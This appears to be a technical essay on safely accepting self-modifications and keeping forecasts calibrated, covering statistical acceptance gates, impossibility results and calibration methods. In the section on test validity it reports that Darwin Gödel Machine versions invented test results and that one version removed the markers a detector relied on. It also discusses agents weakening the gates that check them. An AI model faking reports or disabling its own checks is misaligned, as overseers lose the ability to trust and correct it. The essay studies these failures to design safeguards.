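The tiling theorems for UDT assume an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows how much can go wrong if the agent falls slightly short of this.

Their agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step, and counts each later step at γ times the weight of the one before. If γ is 0.9, the best possible future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. At every step the agent can also replace its whole policy at no cost. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that this freedom does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. Tětek and colleagues suppose instead that the agent starts with a choice whose expected value is at most ε below that of the best one. They prove that the expected loss from self-modification, as valued at step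 t, is at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

A loss of δ at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The initial choice loses at most ε by the agent's initial estimate, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the value of the best possible future, since the agent can't lose more than that. Some agents come within a factor of γ of this bound. The table shows the bound for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

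| Step | Largest expected loss | Share of the best possible future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 45 | 1.03 | 10% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

At the start, everything from step 67 onwards is worth slightly less than 0.01 in total, so an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.01 could install a policy that ruins all of it. If the agent couldn't modify itself, it would choose again at step 67, when those losses would count in full. If its choice was still within 0.01 of the best, it would lose at most 0.01 from then on.

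Errors of knowledge have a different effect. Suppose the agent maximises perfectly but its probabilities are off by up to 0.01. With the same γ, it can lose up to about 1.65 units. This is much more than the 0.01 in the first row, but the bound doesn't grow with time. The agent still takes the best action according to its almost correct beliefs, and has no reason to install a policy that looks worse by those beliefs. The same is true of small errors in its utility function or discounting.

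These findings are consistent with the tiling theorems. Tětek and colleagues assume that self-modification has no direct effect on the environment or on utility, which is much the same as assuming fairness. If ε is 0, their bound on the loss is also 0. The two sets of results differ because only Demski and colleagues assume exact maximisation. The tiling theorems also judge a rewrite by the original agent's expected utility, whereas Tětek and colleagues measure the utility that remains at step t, when losses that the original agent barely counted have become large. The third tiling theorem lets a rewrite fix only one later action, while Tětek and colleagues let it replace every later one.

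The bound describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents would deteriorate this badly. They also leave out any way for people to correct the agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that rewrites that improve performance can make later correction less effective, because the agent may lose the ability to generalise from limited feedback.

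The same arithmetic suggests a precaution for the forecasting program. Suppose every rewrite expires after ten steps, and the original program then decides whether to reinstall it. If the original program is within 0.01 of the best choice each time, the expected loss at any step is at most 0.01/0.9⁹, or about 0.026. The mechanism that restores the original program has to be somewhere no rewrite can change it.

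## Accepting changes on the strength of tests

The forecasting program can't prove that B will forecast better than A, and the tiling theorems don't cover a routine that reacts to each day's news. But the program can run both routines on the same questions and compare the results. Under an acceptance test, the program adopts a change only if the gain on fresh data passes a threshold it set beforehand. The test has some chance of error, which is hard to keep small when the program tests one change after another.

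### How repeated tests mislead

A forecast's score is 1 minus its Brier penalty, so scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. For each question, the program subtracts A's score from B's, giving a difference between −1 and 1. B's measured gain is the average difference over the test questions, and its true gain is the average over all the questions the program might face. Using the same questions for both routines removes much of the noise, because a hard question lowers both scores.

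B can score higher than A by luck even if it is no better. Suppose a test passes a useless change 5% of the time. If the program tests 20 useless proposals on separate data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 proposals, it is over 99%.

Picking the best of several variants adds another error. Suppose the program drafts 20 variants exactly as good as A, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 0.01. The best of the 20 will show a gain of about 0.019 on average, although its true gain is zero. Only retesting it on fresh questions can remove this bias.

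The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much a system can improve without such precautions. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others introduced it in 2025 as a practical variant of the original Gödel machine that uses benchmark scores instead of proofs. It is a coding agent that edits its own code. Each new version attempts programming tasks. The system archives the versions that still work and favours high scorers when it picks the next one to modify. Its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

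A gain of 30 points is too large to be luck. If 80 versions each attempted 200 tasks with a 50% chance of success on each, the highest score would be only about 9 points above 50% on average. But an edit that raises the score by two or three points could easily be useless, and the system has no rule for telling such edits from real improvements.

### One error budget for every test

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Gödel machine's requirement that every change be justified, but allows the justification to be statistical. Its procedure separates proposing a change from confirming it.

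1. Draft changes and screen them on development data, as often as necessary.
2. Choose one candidate. Freeze it, along with the current version, the score, the sampling rule and the test.
3. Reserve a share αₖ of the error budget for this test, the k-th, before seeing any of its results.
4. Compare the candidate with the current version on fresh cases, and adopt it only if it passes at level αₖ.
5. Record the result. The share stays spent even if the candidate fails or a crash interrupts the test.

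Suppose the kth test, given everything that happened before it, has probability at most αₖ of passing a change that is not an improvement. If the αₖ add up to at most δ, the chance of ever adopting such a change is at most δ. The proof uses only the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. The tests don't have to be independent, so the program can use earlier results to draft later proposals.

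One way to divide a budget of 0.05 over an unlimited series of tests is to give the k-th test 0.05/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first m shares add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(m+1)), which never reaches 0.05. With 20 useless proposals, the chance of a false acceptance is at most 4.8% instead of 64%.

If the program always uses the same score and changes only by adopting candidates that pass the test, then with probability at least 95% all the changes it adopts are improvements by that score. This doesn't guarantee any progress, because a test that rejects every candidate has the same property.

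Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of cases a test needs. For differences between −1 and 1, the chance that the measured gain over n cases exceeds the true gain by t or more is at most exp(−nt²/2). Setting this equal to α shows that a measured gain of g is enough when

n > 2 ln(1/α)/g²

For a measured gain of 0.05 at the first test, α is 0.025 and n is 800 × ln 40, or about 2,950. The table also gives the number of cases that ensures a 90% chance of accepting a change whose *true* gain is 0.05. This number is larger because such a change shows a measured gain below 0.05 about half the time.

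| Test | Share of the budget | Cases to certify a measured gain of 0.05 | Cases for a 90% chance of certifying a true gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 2,950 | 9,460 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 3,830 | 10,980 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 6,160 | 14,730 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 9,770 | 20,100 |

The number of questions each test needs grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the share, but it is still large for a forecaster. If 100 questions resolve each week, the first test takes about seven months and the tenth about fourteen. Detecting a gain of 0.01, about what the program gained by correcting its overconfidence, takes 25 times as many questions.

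Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest case, in which B often beats or loses to A by a full point. Two routines that use the same news usually give similar forecasts. If their scores on a question typically differed by about 0.1, an average gain of 0.01 over 400 questions would be two standard errors. A test that uses the observed spread can therefore need far fewer cases, though an exact guarantee requires more cases than this rough calculation suggests.

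### Stopping early without cheating

The figures in the table hold only if the program fixes the number of cases beforehand and checks the result once. A program that checks after every question and stops as soon as the result is favourable is more likely to accept a change because of luck.

Wu and colleagues also describe a test that works like a series of bets and allows constant checking. The program starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes a fraction λ of its wealth on B at each question. Its wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λX, where X is B's score minus A's. When B is no better than A, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above $1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/α is at most α. The program can stop and adopt B as soon as its wealth reaches $40 at the first test, or $2,200 at the tenth.

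A poor choice of stake can make the test miss a real improvement, though it never makes false acceptances more likely. Suppose B beats A by a full point on 55% of the questions and loses by a full point on the rest, for a true gain of 0.10. With a stake of λ = 0.2, the wealth tends to shrink slightly, because a win does not fully make up for a loss of the same size. With λ = 0.1, it grows by about 0.5% a question and typically reaches $40 after about 740 questions.

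### What the budget buys

To test the budget's effect, Wu and colleagues first used a problem where they knew the true effect of every change. A program adjusted how finely it divided an interval when computing integrals, and its score was the share of 36 integrals it got right to within 0.001. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, a quick screen on eight cases accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of runs. The full procedure accepted no such changes. It also raised the final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test of each proposal, without a shared budget, also accepted no such changes and used fewer comparisons.

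In a second set of simulations, the shared budget did reduce the proportion of runs with any non-improving change, from between 3% and 4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and it missed more real improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted about 0.3 helpful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for separate 5% tests, so the program lost about one helpful change per run to avoid a mostly harmless mistake in one run out of 26.

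Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image classifier. The first candidate had continued training at a lower learning rate. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, its accuracy was 11.9 percentage points higher than the current version's, so the program adopted it. The next candidate, trained from the adopted version, had gained 0.4 points on development data but lost 0.02 points on fresh draws, so the program kept the adopted version. Two tests are too few to show whether the error rate holds over a long run. Wu and colleagues no longer count some gains from their earlier experiments as certified, because the lower bounds they had plotted for those gains never rose above zero.

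A long enough series of tests can also stop progress. If every test has the same fixed limit on how strongly its evidence can favour an improvement over no improvement, fewer and fewer changes can pass as the shares shrink. Wu and colleagues prove that the total number of acceptances is then finite. Their bound is astronomically large for tests of 512 cases, so it doesn't predict when progress would end. The program can avoid the problem by using more cases in later tests, which the table shows is practical.

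### Tolerating some bad changes

Later systems for self-improving agents use different tests to decide which changes to accept. RSEA selects changes using data that was not used to draft them. PACE applies a betting test to each change but doesn't limit errors across rounds. SEA builds Wu and colleagues' budget into a larger agent design, which hasn't been proved safe as a whole.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, allow mistakes but limit how common they can be. Their method, TRUST, controls the false evolution rate, which is

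expected value of (bad changes accepted)/(all changes accepted)

A change is "bad" if it lowers the true score by at least a tolerance ε. The fraction for a run is the share of accepted changes that are bad. If a program accepts ten changes and three of them are bad, the fraction is 30%. If it accepts nothing, the fraction counts as 0.

TRUST gives each test a share of a total budget q. The level of a test is its share multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far, up to a cap. Suppose q is 0.30 and the program divides it evenly over 30 rounds. Each test's share is 0.01, so the first test has a level of 0.01 and needs imaginary wealth of $100 to pass. After four acceptances the level is 0.05, and $20 is enough. The gate can be less strict then because one more mistake matters less when the program has already accepted several changes.

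The guarantee follows from the same observation. If the program has accepted R changes and now accepts a bad one, the final total will be at least R + 1, so this mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the fraction. The chance of accepting a bad change is at most the level of the test, so the expected addition is at most that level divided by R + 1, which is the charge. The charges total at most q, so the false evolution rate is also at most q.

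A language model adjusts how much of the budget each proposal gets, based on how promising the proposal looks. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the model sets that amount before the test begins. If the model's judgement is poor, the program may miss improvements.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about reused test cases. TRUST draws its cases from a fixed pool and returns them after each round, so a later proposal may exploit what earlier tests revealed. To compensate, the method raises the threshold for accepting a change by β on cases it has used before. With the settings in the experiments, the guarantee holds only if a change that truly loses 0.10 still has an expected loss of at least 0.08 on reused cases. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the right value of β from data.

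They also prove that, for a fixed number of rounds and a positive tolerance, the gate accepts nearly all improvements as the pool and the tests grow without limit. The theorem assumes that each test uses a vanishing share of the pool and that the chance of no improvement ever being proposed tends to zero. A further theorem gives a lower bound on the final gain, which subtracts the losses that the tolerance permits.

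The experiments covered two reading benchmarks and one coding benchmark, each with two language models. The agents revised their own instructions, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples and five runs per setting.

| Gate | Average gain in score | Accepted changes that were not improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any measured gain | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
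| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

Wu and colleagues' budget was too strict here. One version of their gate never accepted a change, and the other accepted only three across all runs. With only 200 cases, Hoeffding's inequality requires a measured gain of about 0.19 even at the 0.025 level.

The table also shows that the greedy gate, which accepts every measured gain, did almost as well as TRUST, although nearly half of the changes it accepted failed to help. Its final gain was higher than TRUST's in two of the six settings. Its typical mistakes must have been small, or later changes made up for them. TRUST's benefit was clearer during the run, where its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the greedy gate.

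A steady decline can go undetected if each loss is within the tolerance. With ε at 0.10, a change that loses 0.09 doesn't count as bad. Five such changes in a row would lower a score from 0.80 to 0.35 with a false evolution rate of zero. The experiments showed no such decline, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this danger in 2021 for updates to medical prediction software, calling it "bio-creep". Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the current one would limit the total loss.

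### Limiting what the program can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give conditions under which a program can safely reuse one validation set without guessing a value like β. They consider everything the program could turn into.

Each version of a learning program can choose from some family of prediction rules. The family's VC dimension measures its flexibility as the largest number of cases for which it contains a rule matching each possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1, since they can match either answer to one case but can't say yes to a smaller x and no to a larger one. A very flexible family can fit any record perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the chosen rule's next prediction will be right.

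Wang and colleagues combine the families of rules of all the versions of the program that its policy could lead to. They prove that this combined family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that some number of examples is enough to get close to the best rule in the family with high probability, whatever process generates the examples. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed process.

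Limiting the flexibility of each version separately is not enough. Suppose each version contains just one rule, and so has no flexibility, but the program can move to a version with any rule. Together the versions contain every rule, so by searching through them the program can fit its data as freely as if it had started with all the rules.

The proposed safeguard has two gates. The capacity gate accepts a new version only if its rule belongs to a family of VC dimension at most K that the designers fixed before seeing the validation data. The validation gate requires the measured error to fall by at least 2ε + τ. The margin ε is set so that, with high probability, every rule in the family has a measured error within ε of its true error. The old and new measured errors can then each be off by at most ε, so the true error must fall by at least τ. Because the margin holds for all rules in the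 family at once, the program can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best rule in the family has an error of 0.20, a τ of 0.01 allows at most ten changes.

The margin ε is proportional to the square root of (K + ln(1/δ))/n, where δ is the permitted chance that the margin fails. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a family with K = 50 would need about 132,000 validation cases for a margin of 0.02. Under the budget of Wu and colleagues, 22 tests with a measured gain of 0.05 each would together use roughly the same number. So a reusable set saves cases only when a program will run many tests.

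A large language model has far too much capacity for this bound to be informative. Wang and colleagues grant that flexible models often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts. Their result shows when a guarantee exists for every possible source of data, and a system without one won't necessarily fail. They report no experiments. For the forecasting program, a fixed list of variants is more practical than a cap on VC dimension. If the program drafts 1,000 variants before looking at the validation questions, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 13,200 independent questions are enough for every variant's measured average error to be within 0.02 of its true value, with 95% confidence.

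Only some changes make the family larger. Switching to another training method changes how the program searches a family, while adding memory or new tools may change what the program can express. A change can also remove abilities. Wang and colleagues show that a learner restricted to a fixed number of memory states can fail at a problem as simple as finding the cut-off c.

### Why no gate works for every proposal

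All these gates sometimes reject improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject every other program. Suppose the current program outputs 0 on some input, and an improvement is any program that outputs 1 instead. A proposed rewrite can contain a copy of the gate and run it on the rewrite's own code. The rewrite then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way.

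The same trick defeats a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every input, because an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad proposal harder to write, but the proposal still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to gates that consult a person.

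The theorem rules out only gates that make neither kind of error. It allows the statistical gates and a gate that requires proofs, because both can miss improvements. The gate that requires proofs misses infinitely many, because a computer can list everything that a theory proves but can't list all the true improvements.

Time limits remove the difficulty. If the score counts only what a program does within T steps and the list of proposals is finite, the gate can run each one for T steps and pick an improvement whenever there is one. The self-defeating rewrite no longer works, because it would have to run the gate to get the verdict. That takes longer than T steps, so the rewrite runs out of time and scores 0.

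This guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. In the following example of ten tasks, each version solves one more task quickly than the previous version but fails one more altogether.

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved too late to count | Failed | Score with the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
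| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every change passes a test that measures the limited score without error, so more data wouldn't help. The loss can occur even if no proposal is deceptive. An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal it.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

A certificate covers one score, averaged over one population of cases. Suppose B gains 0.03 on 98% of questions and loses 0.50 on the other 2%, which concern financial crises. Its true average gain is about 0.019, and a large enough test will certify that gain. Anyone who uses the program mainly for warnings about crises would be worse off with B.

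The conclusions a test supports also depend on the population sampled. The certificate for the image classifier covers the pool of images from which Wu and colleagues drew, so it doesn't by itself extend to photographs from elsewhere. It also covers only one trained model. Showing that the lower learning rate is generally better would take many separate training runs. Testing the forecasting program during a calm year gives little evidence about how it would perform in a volatile one. If hundreds of the test questions depend on the same recession, treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

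The Darwin Gödel Machine had a more troubling version of this problem. Its developers reported that some versions produced false reports of running tests, then relied on the invented results. The benchmark score measured whether the final code worked and didn't directly penalise false reports about how the agent had produced it. A certificate for that score would not have detected those reports either.

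### Changes to the tester

The developers then gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a score for avoiding these false reports. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing even though the problem remained. A statistical test using that detector's results would have shown a large improvement.

Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test code and the record of the budget sit in a protected layer that no candidate can bypass or rewrite. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption about their two gates. They point out that an agent that maximises its own utility may have reason to weaken a gate that blocks it. The gate must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the cap on what the program can become. A gate that checks such changes needs protection in turn, and Wang and colleagues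 don't claim to have ended this regress. The top gate in Amin's stack of proof-checking gates has the same problem.

Ordinary access controls can protect most of the forecasting program's tester. A separate system can hold the confirmation questions, settle the outcomes and run the comparison, and B can be denied permission to write to any of it. Sometimes the tester does need to change, for example because the scoring rule gives too little weight to rare disasters. Test scores can't justify the new rule, because the old rule is the one being replaced and relying on scores from the new rule would assume that it is right. The people who rely on the forecasts therefore have to decide which errors matter most to them.

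After such a change, the program should continue the count of tests from where it stopped. If it went back to the first test instead, each restart would give it a fresh budget of 0.05. After 20 restarts, the guaranteed limit on the chance of a false acceptance would exceed 100%.

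## Keeping confidence calibrated after a change

Suppose the forecasting program has replaced A with B. Of the 500 resolved forecasts that A made at 80%, 350 (70%) came true. Of the 60 that B has made at 80% since the switch, 54 (90%) came true. A's record suggests lowering B's next 80% forecast to 70%, while B's own record suggests raising it to 90%. But B's record is short, so its 90% rate has a standard error of about 4 points.

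### How much of the old record still counts

In 2000, Ibrahim and Chen proposed a way to combine two such records, called the power prior. Statisticians use it to bring earlier clinical trials into the analysis of a new one. Let θ be the frequency with which B's 80% forecasts come true. The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability that this value gives to the data. The power prior raises the likelihood from the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

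prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of θ from the old data)^a × (initial prior for θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". For a record of successes and failures, the formula multiplies the old counts by a. If we ignore the initial prior, the program's estimate is (350a + 54)/(500a + 60).

| Weight a | A's record counts as | Combined record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 of 500 | 404 of 560 | 72% |
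| 0.1 | 35 of 50 | 89 of 110 | 81% |
| 0 | nothing | 54 of 60 | 90% |

A program with several past versions can weight each version's record separately, as *From priors to performance* (2026) describes for multiple historical datasets.

The formula doesn't determine a. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that minimises the expected logarithmic penalty on the new forecasts. For a single frequency and N old forecasts, it is

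a = 1/(1 + 2ND)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new frequency is from the old one. If the frequencies are equal, D is 0 and the old record counts in full. Otherwise the old record counts for at most 1/(2D) new forecasts, however long it is. If B's true frequency were 76%, D would be about 0.009 and A's 500 forecasts would count for about 50 of B's, roughly the one-tenth weight in the table. If it were 90%, D would be about 0.15 and A's 500 forecasts would count for about three.

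A rough estimate of D is enough, because doubling the best weight adds only about 0.15 to the total penalty on all later forecasts. But if B's true frequency is 90%, giving A's record full weight would add about 74 in the long run.

The program doesn't know B's true frequency, so it can't calculate D and has to choose a weight some other way. It may know what the change affected. If it has a proof that B gives the same numbers as A on every question about elections, A's record on elections should count in full. It may also know how earlier changes turned out. If past rewrites typically moved the frequency by about six points in either direction, a weight of one-tenth is reasonable before B has any results. In this case, B's results now also suggest that one-tenth is too high, since the observed gap is 20 points, more than four standard errors.

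Another approach puts a prior on the weight *a* and estimates it from the data. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) found that this method can ignore the old record completely but can never count it in full. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen et al. (2023) proved for a broad class of models that the estimated weight tends to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and that it doesn't tend to one even if they agree perfectly. Reznik considers the fall to zero correct behaviour, because a tiny share of a huge record can still be worth 1/(2D) forecasts, but he considers the failure to approach one a real loss.

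The program doesn't need to lower the weight over time, because B's results will eventually outnumber A's. If 900 of B's first 1,000 forecasts come true, a weight of one-tenth gives an estimate of 89%.

The estimate will be wrong if B already includes a correction for A's overconfidence and A's record gets any weight above zero, because that weight then makes the same correction twice. It will also be wrong if B's 60 forecasts include some from the acceptance test. The program chose B for doing well on those forecasts, so they will make B look better than it is.

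### Calibration on every sequence

Any weight above zero requires an assumption about how far the change moved the frequency, and even a weight of zero requires the assumption that B's future will resemble its short past. Some forecasting methods have guarantees that require neither assumption, because they hold for every possible sequence of outcomes.

In 1985, Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. Such a forecaster's code and the earlier outcomes fix each forecast, so anyone with a copy of the code can construct a sequence in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the errors at any given forecast value have the same sign, so they never average out.

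This is compatible with Dawid's earlier theorem that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated. The forecaster gives each outcome in this sequence a probability of at most one-half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing its forecasts partly at random. The outcome may depend on everything that happened before and on the probability of each possible forecast, but not on which forecast the forecaster actually draws. With high probability, the forecaster is then calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

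In a simple version, the program uses only ten forecasts (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%), each with a range of 5 points either side. It follows two rules.

1. If there is a forecast whose past frequency lies within its range, or which it has never used, make that forecast.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has come true too often and the higher too seldom, and choose between them at random.

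Such a pair always exists when the second rule applies. The 5% forecasts can't have come true too seldom, because their range starts at zero, and the 95% forecasts can't have come true too often. So somewhere between them, the forecasts must switch from coming true too often to coming true too seldom.

Suppose 76 of 100 forecasts of 65% came true, 6 more than the 70 that their range allows, and 68 of 100 forecasts of 75% came true, 2 fewer than the 70 that their range requires. The program then forecasts 65% with probability 1/4 and 75% with probability 3/4. If the event happens, the excess grows if the forecast was 65%, and the shortfall shrinks if it was 75%. If the event doesn't happen, the excess shrinks or the shortfall grows instead. The program's total error is the sum of the squares of all its excesses and shortfalls. With these odds, the expected increases and decreases in total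 error cancel whether or not the event happens, except for a remainder of at most 1 per round.

After T rounds, the expected sum of squares is therefore at most T, and the ten excesses and shortfalls total at most √(10T) on average. For 10,000 rounds, this is 316, or about 3 points per forecast, in addition to the 5 points that the ranges allow. Using more forecasts makes the ranges narrower but leaves fewer rounds for each. With the best compromise, the total calibration error grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Researchers have since found methods whose error grows more slowly, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) continues this work.

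The guarantee fails if the outcome can respond to the forecast the program actually draws. If the program publishes 75%, traders can react to that number and make it wrong, just as they could with a deterministic forecast. To prevent this, the program would have to keep each forecast private until the question resolves.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The two rules never refer to the news, or even to the question. A program that follows them can be calibrated about oil prices without any information about what oil is. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) notes that this can seem discouraging, because a forecaster with no information can imitate an expert who knows the true process. So passing a calibration test is not, by itself, evidence that B knows anything.

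Two calibrated forecasters can have different Brier scores. If an event happens every second day, a program that always predicts 50% has an average penalty of 0.25, while one that has learned the pattern and predicts 100% or 0% accordingly has a penalty of zero. After a change, the program should therefore check B's Brier score as well as B's calibration.

The program can also combine the guarantee with B's knowledge by running a separate copy of the two rules for each credence that B gives. One copy handles all the questions to which B gives 80%, another those to which it gives 60%, and so on. Each copy corrects one of B's credences, and the corrected forecasts keep whatever distinction B draws between likely and unlikely events. The program learns more slowly this way because each copy receives only some of the questions.

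### Ranges with a running correction

For quantities such as prices, the program can give a range instead of a credence. Suppose that each day it gives a range for the next day's Brent price, and the target is for the price to fall outside the range on 10% of days. A conformal method sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of past predictions were within $3 of the actual price, tomorrow's range is the predicted price plus or minus $3. This works if tomorrow's error is like the past ones, which it may not be after a switch to B.

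Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a correction that needs no such assumption. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the level the program uses on day t, so that the range covers a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. Let errₜ be 1 if the price falls outside the range and 0 otherwise. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The step size γ controls how quickly the level changes. With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and widens the next range. Each hit raises the level by 0.001 and narrows the next range, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

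After T rounds, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

If the starting level α₁ is also 0.10, the bound is 0.91/(0.01T), which is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.9 percentage points after 10,000.

The proof takes two steps.

1. The level never leaves the interval from −γ to 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the method gives a range that includes every price, so the next round can't be a miss and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next round must be a miss and the level falls.
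2. The total change in the level is γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ. Because the level stays within a fixed interval, this total is bounded, and dividing it by Tγ gives the bound on the average.

The proof requires only that the predictor's widest range include everything and its narrowest include nothing. The bound therefore still holds if the program replaces A with B on day 500, or even changes the predictor every day. A slightly looser bound holds for the period after the switch alone. The level may be anywhere in its interval on the day of the switch, so the bound for the first 1,000 days with B is about 10 percentage points instead of 9.

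If B's ranges are much too narrow at first, the correction limits how many times in a row the program can miss. Starting from a level of 10%, it can miss at most 12 times in a row, because the level then drops below 0 and the next range includes every price. A larger step size makes the correction faster but the ranges unstable. At γ = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 rounds is only 1 percentage point, but a single miss moves the level from 10% to 1%.

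Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility with a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005. Over two-year windows, the share of days when volatility was inside the predicted range stayed close to 90% with the correction, but dropped far below that without it for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They displayed four of the 12 stocks they examined because the uncorrected method clearly failed on those four, but they report that the corrected method did well on all 12.

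The method needs feedback after every round. If outcomes take 100 days to arrive, B can miss 100 times before the level changes. The program must also receive the outcomes of all its forecasts, not just the ones it traded on.

The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this weaker than the usual guarantee. Suppose one day in ten is volatile. A program that misses on 2% of calm days and 82% of volatile days has an overall miss rate of 10%. So does a program that gives a range including every possible price on nine days and an empty range on the tenth. A user who needs a reliable range for a particular day can't depend on either program. A program can run a separate correction for volatile days if it can recognise them in advance, but each correction then needs its own long run of outcomes.

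### What retraining does to language models

Language models are a useful test because researchers often retrain them and can measure the same model before and after. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A's record, with groups at 60%, 80% and 95%, has an expected calibration error of about 0.08.

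OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's confidence in its answers to exam questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers. The paper attributes this to the training objectives. The first two models were trained with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to honest probabilities, and the preference training didn't use one.

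Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, often gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model then loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. With a logarithmic penalty, the model could sometimes do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence,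 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
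|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward lowered the calibration error on similar questions without teaching the model when to be less confident. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its error rate of 37%, as happens when a model gives every answer 100% confidence, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. The new reward improved calibration on both, but an error of 0.21 is still large. A program that checked its calibration only on the kind of question it had trained on would badly overestimate how well calibrated it was on other kinds.

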